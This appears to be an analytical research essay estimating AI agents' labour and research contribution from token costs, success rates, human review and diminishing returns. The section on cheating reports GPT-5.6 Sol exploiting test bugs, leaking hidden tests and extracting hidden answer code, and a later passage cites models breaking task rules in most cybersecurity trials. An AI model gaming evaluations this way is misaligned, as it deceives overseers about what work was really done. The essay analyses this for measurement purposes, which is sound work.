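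The companies reported these numbers themselves, and it is easier to reduce token use on a benchmark of short bug fixes than on a long project. Users can also offset the savings by having the model reason for longer. OpenAI introduced the "xhigh" setting, which does this, in the same release as the 30% reduction. Kan and colleagues saw their engineers raise Opus 4.7's effort level so that it would gather enough context for complex tasks. One of their engineers found GPT-5.5 too cautious about changing code, which saved tokens but produced worse fixes. Using fewer tokens isn't more efficient if a person has to redo the fix.

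### How costs can rise and fall at once

Ord and Epoch AI are mostly measuring different things. Ord looked at models that were among the best at release, working up to the limit of their ability, while Epoch AI tracked the price of a fixed level of ability as newer models arrived. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that harder tasks often need more steps, and that users pay for those steps every time, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training over all its users. But it disagrees with him about how long the extra cost to users lasts.

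*The Price of Progress*, a 2025 study of AI prices, estimates that the cost of running frontier models rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are getting larger and reasoning for longer, while the price of a fixed level of performance falls. It also cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on a general set of competition maths problems but only 3.2-fold on the harder AIME. Savings may therefore be smaller on harder work, although two benchmarks are too few to establish that.

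The same pattern appears on a smaller scale between o1 and o3, both at high effort. On MATH level 5, where o1 already scored 95%, o3 scored 98% with 22% fewer tokens. On GPQA Diamond, which is harder, o3 scored 82% to o1's 77% but used 20% more tokens.

Suppose a new model can barely do a certain kind of project, using 100 million tokens per workday. The example fleet then supplies 200,000 worker-equivalents for that work. If later models need a fifth as many tokens each year, the fleet supplies 1 million worker-equivalents for the same work after one year and 5 million after two. By then the newest model may be doing harder projects, again at 100 million tokens per workday, and the fleet still supplies only 200,000 worker-equivalents for those.

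If costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year, the rates Epoch AI gives, the delay that worries Ord is fairly short for costs like those on his chart. An agent at o3's $350 an hour would need a threefold reduction to match an engineer at $120, which would take six to eight months. If a task first costs a hundred times the human price, matching that price would take two to three years. Epoch AI adds that the decline may slow, since very small models may never be good general agents. It also notes that benchmarks may exaggerate the decline, because models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on them.

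Comparing costs also understates what a new model adds, because more tokens can't always make up for less ability. GPT-4o's time horizon on METR's tasks levels off at around ten minutes, so a fleet running it couldn't do two-hour tasks reliably with any number of tokens. For such work, the fleet is equivalent to close to zero workers, whatever divisor is used.

### The example fleet at four divisors

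The table matches each divisor with the kind of work that comes closest to it.

| Output tokens per workday | Worker-equivalents | Closest measured work |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200 million | SemiAnalysis's wordier office tasks, counting output only; contest maths with reasoning off is lower, at 57,000 |
| 1 million | 20 million | Contest maths with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning on; GPT-5's most economical software tasks |
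| 10 million | 2 million | GPT-5's most token-hungry software tasks in Epoch AI's range |
| 100 million | 200,000 | GPT-5 on two-hour software tasks, if Ord's dollar figures are right |

The first row gives too high a count for office work, because agents also use chip time to read long inputs. The middle rows have the best support, which comes from token counts on tasks with known or standard human completion times.

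The last row depends on the price used to convert dollars into tokens. At GPT-5's list price of $10 per million output tokens, $120 an hour buys 12 million tokens, or 96 million in an eight-hour day. But METR based its estimate on o1, whose output tokens cost six times as much. If METR used o1's price unchanged, $120 represents 2 million tokens an hour, or 16 million a day, and the fleet would supply 1.25 million workers for these tasks. A divisor of 100 million tokens per workday is plausible for work at the limit of a model's ability, particularly at the highest effort settings, but so far the evidence for it is indirect.

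## How low reliability changes the count

Work at the limit of a model's ability often fails, and failed attempts use tokens too. The simplest correction spreads their cost over the attempts that succeed:

tokens per accepted output = tokens per attempt ÷ p

An accepted output is a finished piece of work that passes the check its user would apply, and p is the chance that one attempt produces it. At a 50% success rate, an accepted output takes two attempts on average, and at 10% it takes ten. If an attempt at a workday's tasks uses one million tokens, the example fleet supplies 10 million worker-equivalents at 50% and 2 million at 10%, compared with 20 million if every attempt succeeded.

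The same arithmetic can be done in dollars with results from GDPx, a test SemiAnalysis published in November 2026. It gives agents long, realistic tasks in 11 fields, with up to eight hours for each. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article from a Turkish technology site, reports that the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks at an average cost of $51 per attempt, or about $430 per completed task. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon completed 10.9% at $16 per attempt, or about $150 per completed task, so the slightly less reliable agent completed nearly three times as many tasks for the same money. Every model scored zero in law, so a cost per completed task can't be calculated for that field.

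Halving the count is a small correction compared with the uncertainty in the divisor. But the formula assumes that repeated attempts at a task fail independently and that someone can recognise a success with almost no effort. If either assumption is wrong, the count can fall by far more than half.

### Ord's half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's results fit a constant risk of failure for every minute that a task would take a person. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so each agent has a half-life, which is its 50% time horizon:

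probability of success = 0.5^(t ÷ H)

As in METR's curve, t is the time the task takes a person and H is the horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord suggested that a long task is a chain of smaller ones that must all go right, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

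Suppose an agent has a one-hour horizon and the task takes a person eight hours. The chance of success is 0.5^8, or one in 256. Here an agent-hour is the work that would take a person an hour. If every run goes to the end, a success takes 256 × 8 = 2,048 agent-hours on average. Restarting each run as soon as it went wrong would reduce this to about 370.

Now suppose someone can check the work after every hour and have the agent repeat only the hour that failed. Each hour takes two attempts on average, so the whole task takes about 16 agent-hours. Checking alone cuts the work by a factor of 128. The table extends the calculation to other checking intervals, assuming that checks are free and always right, and that one uninterrupted pass through the task uses one million tokens.

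| Time between checks | Agent-hours per finished task | Worker-equivalents from the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (only at the end) | 2,048 | 78,000 |
| 4 hours | 128 | 1.25 million |
| 2 hours | 32 | 5 million |
| 1 hour | 16 | 10 million |
| 15 minutes | 9.5 | 17 million |

Not all work allows this. A programmer can test a function before writing the next one, but a flaw in the design of an experiment may only show up in the results. METR also tries to choose tasks that don't split easily into independent pieces, so an eight-hour task that someone can check every hour is easier than most of METR's eight-hour tasks.

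### Measured 80% horizons

Under Ord's formula, the 80% horizon, the length of task that an agent completes four times out of five, is 32% of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise. Across models, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 17% to 25% as long as 50% horizons.

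Claude Opus 4.5 was much further from the prediction. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The 80% horizon was 9% of the 50% horizon, and Ord's formula would have put it at 93 minutes. A company that needed four successes out of five would have gained almost nothing over older models, despite the record 50% horizon.

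Both horizons came from METR's older test suite, which had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so the exact ratio for Opus 4.5 is doubtful. However, the other models also fell short of 32%. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of these long tasks to 31, which narrowed the confidence intervals for recent models.

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026. A new analysis of METR's data had added another parameter, k:

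probability of success = 0.5^((t ÷ H)^k)

This is the original model when k is 1, but when k is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the early stages is more likely to finish. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6. At that value, an agent with a one-hour horizon completes an eight-hour task about once in 11 attempts, compared with once in 256 under the original model. A success then takes about 90 agent-hours without intermediate checks, and checking every hour reduces the work by a factor of six, compared with 128 under the original model.

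A k of 0.6 also puts the 80% horizon at 15% of the 50% horizon, slightly below the range that Kwa and colleagues measured. That k is still too high to fit Opus 4.5, which would need a k of about 0.48. Ord had expected a low k for that model and was puzzled when the estimate came out close to those for other agents.

For work that has to be right 99% of the time, the worker count depends heavily on the choice of formula. Ord notes that the new formula gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's curve does, although the two fit the data about equally well. The count could start from either horizon, and METR has too few very short tasks to show which is right.

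In METR's data, people succeeded on about 50% of tasks that take an hour and a half, and still on more than 20% of those that take 12 hours. If they had failed at a constant rate per hour, they would have succeeded on less than 1% at 12 hours. The human times used in worker counts come only from successful attempts, so a count that corrects for the AI's failures but not for people's is biased against the AI. If both succeed half the time, the two corrections cancel out. However, METR's contractors worked alone on unfamiliar problems, while an employee who gets stuck can usually ask a colleague, so the human correction is probably smaller in ordinary jobs.

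### Tasks that fail every time

The failure rate may not really fall during a task. Ord suggested another explanation in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Some tasks may be harder for AI than others that take people equally long. The hard ones lower the average success rate on short tasks, and the easy ones raise it on long tasks. The resulting curve looks as if the risk of failure falls during each task, even if it stays constant. If so, Opus 4.5 may have failed a fifth of its 27-minute tasks mainly because it failed some of them on every attempt.

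*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's success curves can't distinguish between the two explanations. In one simulation, every task had a constant failure rate but some tasks were harder than others, and fitting Ord's newer formula to the results gave a k of 0.53. From the curve alone, a reader would have concluded that the risk was falling.

If all tasks of a given length were equally hard and failures were a matter of luck, most sets of repeated runs of the same medium-length task would contain both successes and failures. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that in 83% of the sets in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. Its baseline model, which treats runs as independent, predicts about 60%.

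Zhao also used repeated runs to test whether the risk falls within a task and found no clear evidence that it does for any model. For the five best models in METR's older data, the results suggest that the risk rises over at least part of a task. This result depends on assumptions that Zhao says can't be verified with the data, and it disappears in the newer data when only tasks with measured human times are included.

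Retrying helps less when repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. For example, 300 tasks near GPT-5's horizon might divide, as METR's results suggest, into 100 that it always solves, 100 that it never solves and 100 that it solves inconsistently. If each attempt at an inconsistent task has a 50% chance of success, one attempt at every task solves 150, which is two attempts per success, as the simple formula predicts. Allowing up to five attempts per task solves only 197, because GPT-5 never solves 100 of them, and takes 794 attempts, or about four per success. The additional 47 successes take an average of more than ten extra attempts each.

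The example fleet would supply 10 million worker-equivalents if it made one attempt at each task, but only 5 million if it made up to five. If the failures had been independent, five attempts would have solved 97% of the tasks without raising the average number of attempts per success. A company could avoid much of the waste by learning to recognise early which tasks the AI can't do, but people would still have to do those tasks.

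Agreement between runs does help a company that needs an agent to succeed at the same routine every day. Zhao cites an analysis of the task length at which four runs in a row have a 50% chance of all succeeding. That length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, but it would have been four times shorter under Ord's half-life model with independent runs. An agent that has done a particular job once is therefore more likely to do it again than its average success rate implies.

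### How cheating changes the success rate

The value of p also depends on what the evaluator accepts as a success. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

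METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. The table shows how much the horizon changes under other rules. The success rates in the last two columns use METR's curve with the steepness parameter b set to 1.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon (95% interval) | Success on 8-hour tasks | Success on 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours (5–40) | 59% | 22% |
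| Discarded | 71 hours (13–11,400) | 90% | 64% |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours | more than 97% | more than 87% |

METR doesn't regard any of the three horizons as a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR concluded from Sol's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models, so the two longer horizons are probably misleading.

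The worker count varies less than the horizons, which span a 24-fold range. Moving from the strictest rule to the most lenient raises the count by about two thirds on eight-hour tasks and roughly quadruples it on 40-hour tasks.

The strict rule is the natural choice for estimating useful labour, because a customer who asks for a working program gains nothing from one that only found the answers to the tests. The rule could still understate what the model can do. METR believes that the instructions and exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats, and a model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been unavailable. The rule could also overstate the model's ability, because METR can only mark down the cheating it detects.

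### Human review as a limit

In many kinds of work, the only dependable check is a person who reads the result. The number of reviewers can then limit the count more tightly than the number of chips:

AI workdays checked per day = reviewers × 8 ÷ hours of review per AI workday

If each AI workday needs one hour of review, 1,000 reviewers working eight-hour days can support at most 8,000 worker-equivalents a day, and buying more chips wouldn't raise that limit. Using all 20 million worker-equivalents from the example fleet would take 2.5 million reviewers.

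Failures also take up reviewers' time. If half of the results are unusable, the same 1,000 people approve only 4,000 workdays. More generally, the review time per accepted result is the time for one review divided by the success rate, p. When a task takes a person eight hours and the AI succeeds 12% of the time, reviews that average more than 58 minutes use more human time than doing the task by hand, so a company could lose by using the AI even if it has spare chips and cheap tokens.

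Choosing easier tasks lowers the failure rate but increases the number of handovers. Opus 4.5's measured 80% horizon is 27 minutes. A workday contains about 18 tasks of that length, and a reviewer has to check 22 results to approve 18. A workday of tasks at the 50% horizon needs only 3.3 reviews. If checking a short result takes five minutes and checking a long one takes half an hour, reviewers spend 111 minutes on the short tasks and 100 on the long ones, so the more reliable work saves them no time.

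METR's testing shows that human work can lag far behind the agents. METR estimates that the roughly 1,000 runs needed to evaluate one model should take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Part of the delay comes from broken software and restarted runs. The process also includes checking whether the agents had enough tokens and having several people examine every run flagged as a possible cheat.

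### Interventions at OpenAI

OpenAI's September 2026 report provides some evidence on how much help agents need in real research. People intervened at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully over the previous six months.

Success rates that include help from people can't be used directly in the retry formula. Suppose agents complete 40% of these tasks and people intervene in half of the successes. The rate without help might be as low as 20%, which would double the tokens per accepted output. It could also be higher than 20%, because some interventions may have been unnecessary or made only because the researcher changed her mind about what she wanted.

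OpenAI doesn't report how long the interventions took, and a one-line correction counts the same as an afternoon of guidance. If each six-hour task needs one 15-minute intervention, 1,000 people can support 24,000 worker-equivalents a day, three times as many as when each worker-equivalent needs an hour of review per workday. They can support only 2,000 if each task needs three hours of guidance.

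An AI agent classified the sessions, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Results that are hard to judge are likely to need the most human attention, so the published figures may understate the need for supervision.

Agents also save some human time, which a full count would subtract from the hours people spend supervising them. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. OpenAI gives no figure for the time saved or the time spent on supervision.

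Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of tasks AI can handle at work. By his reading, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either the AI 2027 scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which benchmarks mostly leave out. If he is right, a forecast that takes p from the benchmark trend will overestimate the growth in usable labour, and the error will increase each year.

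The slow growth could have other causes. OpenAI says its researchers have been giving agents increasingly complex work. If the tasks in each length category got harder, the measured horizon would rise slowly even while the agents improved. Four months is also a short period, and a few unexpected failures can noticeably change an 80% horizon, as happened with Opus 4.5. Naam's comparison is better evidence that benchmark success rates don't apply to a research organisation's daily work than that progress has slowed.

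### Automated tests and AI reviewers

People may not need to do most of the checking. A program can test code thousands of times a day, and another model can read a report for a small fraction of the tokens it took to write. If AI review adds 10% to the tokens for each attempt and half the attempts succeed, the example fleet's count falls only from 10 million to 9.1 million. If that review also cuts the human time needed per AI workday from an hour to six minutes, 1,000 people can support 80,000 worker-equivalents instead of 8,000.

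Automatic checking works best where correctness has a precise definition. As Newsroom America notes, developers have used automatic checks to train models by trial and error in coding and mathematics. The same checks can therefore improve models and reduce the work of reviewing their output. Such training is harder where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Kwa and colleagues found that agents struggled in settings without clear feedback, so the work that is hardest for people to check may also have the highest failure rate.

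Even in software, a model can pass a test without doing the job, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating showed. In the alignment part of GDPx, models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials, according to Tamindir. A test that checks only the final result could miss such violations.

Small errors by the checker matter most when successes are rare. Suppose an automatic reviewer accepts all good work and wrongly accepts 5% of bad work. The share of accepted results that are good is:

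p ÷ (p + 0.05 × (1 − p))

At a 50% success rate, 95% of accepted results are correct. At a 10% success rate, that share falls to 69%, and at 1% it falls to 17%. For the eight-hour task that succeeds once in 256 attempts, the agent would get an accepted result after about 19 attempts, but 93% of such results would be wrong. Retrying until a result passes can therefore produce a high worker count with very little usable work.

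AI reviewers are already useful for deciding what people should look at. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag possible cheating, and human reviewers then make the final decision. This reduces the reading while people still decide the difficult cases, which is sensible while models remain weaker at judgment than at coding.

Having a second copy of the same model review the work is also a doubtful safeguard. If an agent fails a task every time because it misunderstands the problem, a reviewer with the same misunderstanding may approve the result. Running a program, measuring its speed or comparing its output with a known answer doesn't depend on the model's understanding. Where such checks are possible and the agent can't tamper with them, the retry formula may be close to right. For a legal argument or a plan for a new experiment, the limit is more likely to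 be the number of people qualified to judge it.

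## Why worker-equivalents are not researcher-equivalents

AI can finish every task to its users' satisfaction without speeding up research. If AI systems write 1,000 flawless programs for experiments nobody needed, they have done a lot of work without contributing to research. The number of researcher-equivalents therefore depends on how much the work advances research.

Counting researcher-equivalents requires a measure of research speed. For AI research, one measure is how quickly the time needed to train a model to a fixed standard falls. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means it halved about every nine months. If AI assistance made research 1.5 times as fast, it would halve every six months. The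 researcher-equivalents are the extra people the field would have needed to shorten the halving time from nine months to six without AI.

Any estimate of how much AI has sped up research is rough, because nobody can observe how fast a laboratory would have progressed without AI, and the numbers of researchers and chips grew over the same years.

### What task hours leave out

Suppose a study takes a team ten weeks. The team spends two weeks settling on a question, three writing code, three waiting for training runs and two working out what the results mean. If AI writes the code instantly, the study takes seven weeks, so research goes about 1.4 times as fast. Measured by tasks completed, the AI does three weeks of human work per study. A large fleet of AIs could do that much coding thousands of times a day, but the team would still finish only one study every seven weeks.

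Even if AI instantly did everything except the training runs, the study would still take three weeks, so the speed-up could not exceed a factor of 3.3, however many AI workers the team had.

AI may also be worst at the parts of research that aren't counted as coding hours. In tests on records of Anthropic's own research sessions, Mythos Preview picked a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*. But every test began just before the researcher took a wrong turn. Improving on a choice that turned out badly is easier than improving on researchers' choices in general, and Mythos Preview still failed about a third of the time. Anthropic cautions that Claude has not yet shown the taste to choose which problems matter most.

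### Diminishing returns to extra researchers

More researchers don't speed up research in proportion to their number. They duplicate each other's work, spend time coordinating, move on to less promising ideas and wait for the same chips. A common way to represent this is:

research speed ∝ labour^k

Here k is less than 1, and the computing power available for experiments stays fixed. With 100 times as much labour, research goes ten times as fast if k is 0.5, but only about four times as fast if k is 0.3.

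The Decoder describes one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. If all of that work were research, it would go 10 to 32 times as fast at a k of 0.5, and 4 to 8 times as fast at a k of 0.3.

The formula also works backwards. If a laboratory has N human researchers and AI makes its research m times as fast, then:

researcher-equivalents = N × (m^(1/k) − 1)

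A measured speed-up of 1.5 at k = 0.5 implies 2.25 times the labour, or 1,250 extra researchers for every 1,000 people. The table gives the result for other speed-ups.

| Speed-up in research | Extra researchers per 1,000 at k = 0.5 | Extra researchers per 1,000 at k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1,250 | 2,900 |
| 2 times | 3,000 | 9,100 |
| 4 times | 15,000 | 101,000 |
| 10 times | 99,000 | 2.2 million |

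A lower k gives more researcher-equivalents for the same speed-up, because extra people would have helped less and the laboratory would have needed more of them to match what the AI did. But in a forecast of research speed from a given number of AI workers, a lower k gives a smaller speed-up.

The values 0.5 and 0.3 are illustrations, because k is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard growth model by the economist Charles Jones, which can be written as:

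improvement per year = labour^k × A^(1 − b)

A is the efficiency of existing algorithms, and b reflects how much harder new improvements become as the easy ones run out. When labour and efficiency both grow at steady rates, efficiency in the model grows k ÷ b times as fast as labour. We can therefore estimate the ratio of k to b from historical trends, but not k itself. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who study whether AI could speed up its own development, concluded that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which implies a ratio above 1. A ratio of 1.5 could come from a k of 0.3 and a b of 0.2, or from 0.6 and 0.4. With 100 times the labour, research becomes 4 times as fast in the first case and 16 times as fast in the second. In both cases the gain shrinks as improvements get harder to find.

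The assumption about computing power may matter more than the exact value of k. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, get opposite answers from two models of AI research. In one, labour and computing power are substitutes, so researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. In the other, progress depends on experiments at the scale of the largest AI models, and labour and computing power are strong complements, so extra labour soon stops helping and k effectively falls towards zero.

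AI researchers also use chips to run experiments. If a company takes chips away from experiments to run more copies of an AI, it adds labour but leaves that labour fewer chips for experiments.

### How AI 2027 gets from copies to progress

*AI 2027* describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 in March 2027. The scenario equates them with "50,000 copies of the best human coder sped up by 30x", or 1.5 million top coders. This workforce speeds up algorithmic progress only fourfold, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding labour.

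Suppose OpenBrain had 1,000 human researchers. At k = 0.5, a fourfold speed-up is equivalent to adding 15,000 more, so 100 superb coders would count as one researcher. At k = 0.3, it is equivalent to adding 101,000, or one researcher for every 15 coders. AI 2027 therefore discounts its worker count by a factor of 15 to 100, depending on k and the assumed staff size.

A large discount makes sense given how the scenario defines a superhuman coder. Such a system must do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply, but it doesn't have to know which code is worth writing. In the scenario, Agent-3's predecessor is almost as good as top human experts at designing and carrying out experiments, but only as good as a 25th-percentile company scientist at deciding what to study.

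The scenario's measure of the speed-up itself, the progress multiplier, reflects the time experiments take. A multiplier of 1.5, the forecast for early 2026, means the company makes as much progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without. The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress in the scenario, and the rest comes from more computing power. When the multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, overall AI progress is therefore only about five times as fast.

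At that point OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies, but its research would slow to half speed if the human researchers left. At k = 0.5, halving the speed means losing three quarters of the labour, so the human researchers would count for three times as much as all the copies together. This makes no sense as a comparison of hours worked. The humans supply judgment that the copies lack, and a formula that adds everyone's labour into one total can't represent this.

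### The value of one token of research

The researcher Lukas Finnveden compares a token of model output with a second of a human researcher's time. He argues that anyone with enough computing power to train a very capable model also has enough to run it on an enormous scale. He estimates that the world could generate at least 23 million tokens a second from any model it could train, far more than the number of AI researchers at work at any moment. If each token were worth a second of a researcher's time, AI would already be doing nearly all AI research. AI will therefore start to contribute more than people while its average token is still worth much less than a second of a researcher's time.

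Suppose 100,000 people worldwide do AI research. The example fleet, which counts as 20 million workers at one million tokens each per workday, would match them even if a token were 200 times less useful for research than for ordinary tasks. Each researcher-equivalent could use up to 200 million tokens per workday, or about 7,000 per second over an eight-hour day.

The argument holds only if quantity can make up for quality. Finnveden points out that if it can't, people would keep doing most of the research until a model was good enough, and AI would then overtake them by a wide margin. He also accepts that AI may take over one kind of task at a time. In that case, some tokens would be worth far more than a second of a researcher's time and others would be worth nothing, so the average would be a poor estimate of the value of either.

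### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its own research and development its models do. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company's index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI isn't used, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

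Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. None had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, which amounts to 90,000 eight-hour agent-workdays every day.

We can infer much less about research speed from the 26% than these numbers might suggest. If the work that Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now takes none, the time saved would be worth 351 extra researchers for every 1,000. At k = 0.5, research would go 16% faster. Claude's help with other work would increase this gain, while the time people spend supervising Claude would reduce it.

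The percentage may also overstate how much human work Claude has taken over. If agents make it easy to run extra analyses that nobody would have done by hand, those analyses could raise Claude's share without saving researchers any time. Anthropic built the index by examining Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

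Anthropic's staff have given a higher estimate. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said Mythos Preview roughly quadrupled their output. If all the additional output were useful research labour, research would go twice as fast at k = 0.5 and 1.5 times as fast at k = 0.3. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company, so some of the additional output probably waits for a reviewer.

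Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips, using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. They measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In their model, progress would keep accelerating if each extra point on the index made AI R&D at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point multiplies productivity by 2.4, and a 15% gain multiplies it by 4. They consider both their data and their model very uncertain, and they see signs that the gain per point has been rising.

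### Two research questions given to agents

An index of who does the work can't show whether an AI system could carry out a research project by itself. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model that works with tables of data receives data unlike what it was built for.

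An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's research question without the findings. It had six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and full internet access. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the result as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their collaborators beforehand. Of the 11 who answered a question about technical failures, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

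The research itself was poor. On a scale of one to six, the authors gave the papers a two and a one, both clear rejections. The agents started with hypotheses similar to the authors' own, but tested them only on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and abandoned them too early. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget, although their instructions encouraged them to use all of it. When AI reviewers criticised the design of a study, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design. They also ignored the page limit, so the conference would have rejected both papers unread.

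If we measured by task hours, the agents would get a lot of credit for this. If the engineering would have taken a person three weeks, each agent did 15 workdays of work in six days. If we measured by the effect of the work, they would get close to zero credit, although the authors found a few minor results interesting.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. A weakness in one model or its software is a less likely explanation, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. The bigger uncertainty is how much AI progress comes from open-ended research like this and how much from steadily improving a known score, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. Agents have already beaten expert human results on some problems where the goal is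 to improve a known score.

### How activity shrinks on the way to results

Records from ordinary software companies also show larger gains in activity than in outcomes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity with AI. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer proposes.

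By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had reached 2.09 times their early 2025 level. Some of that rise occurred across the whole company, regardless of AI use. He et al. therefore compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them, so this estimate may still reflect factors other than AI.

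Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold per developer, from $42 to $856 a month, while pull requests rose about 1.7-fold. If token prices stayed the same, a worker count based on those tokens would also have grown about 20-fold. The real growth in AI use was probably smaller, because many developers were switching from Cursor, another coding tool, which the spending figures leave out.

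A pull request is only a step towards a useful product. The typical one grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces, and they did not have to undo a larger share of the changes. But He and colleagues did not measure how much the added code achieved. If a research laboratory had 1.46 times as much labour, its research would go 21% faster at k = 0.5 and 12% faster at k = 0.3.

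Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. If 2.8 times the activity produces 1.3 times the releases, k is about 0.25. This is only a loose comparison, because releasing software isn't research and 180% is the top of a range.

### Why AI researchers might count for more

The values of k above describe human teams, and AI researchers may not face the same limits. Human research has diminishing returns partly because of hiring. A laboratory's thousandth researcher is often less talented than its tenth and needs months to learn what colleagues already know. A company can copy whichever version of a model performs best, and every copy starts with the same knowledge. Ten copies can also follow ten lines of enquiry, after which one copy reads everything they found and continues the work, whereas a human team would need weeks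 of meetings and reports to share as much.

Copies of one model tend to miss the same things, which may be why METR's repeated runs of a task so often ended the same way. A thousand copies may therefore explore fewer different ideas than a thousand people.

A fleet can use some of its labour to make each researcher faster, which avoids some of the problems of a larger team. Suppose a laboratory gets 100 times the labour as ten times as many researchers, each working ten times as fast. If diminishing returns apply only to the number of researchers, with an exponent of k = 0.5, research goes 10 × 10^0.5, or about 32 times, as fast. With 100 times as many researchers at normal speed, it would go ten times as fast. The advantage disappears if the fast researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

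Selection could also help. If one attempt in ten at a research problem produced a good idea, 20 independent attempts would produce at least one 88% of the time. The laboratory would then need a reliable way to recognise the good idea. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewers never accepted their papers through 15 rounds of revision, and they raised many of the same objections as the human experts. This suggests AI may already judge research better than it does research. But both papers were bad, so the reviewers might have rejected any paper.

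Some AI research may also have no human equivalent. Kirgis and colleagues list one project in which agents searched through many ways to train a small language model and beat the best human result. People could have run the same search in principle, but no laboratory would have paid them to. If AI made a laboratory's research ten times as fast and k were 0.3, the formula would put AI's contribution at 2.2 million extra researchers for every 1,000 on staff. No laboratory could hire or organise that many people, so the speed-up itself would be a more useful figure than the number of researchers.
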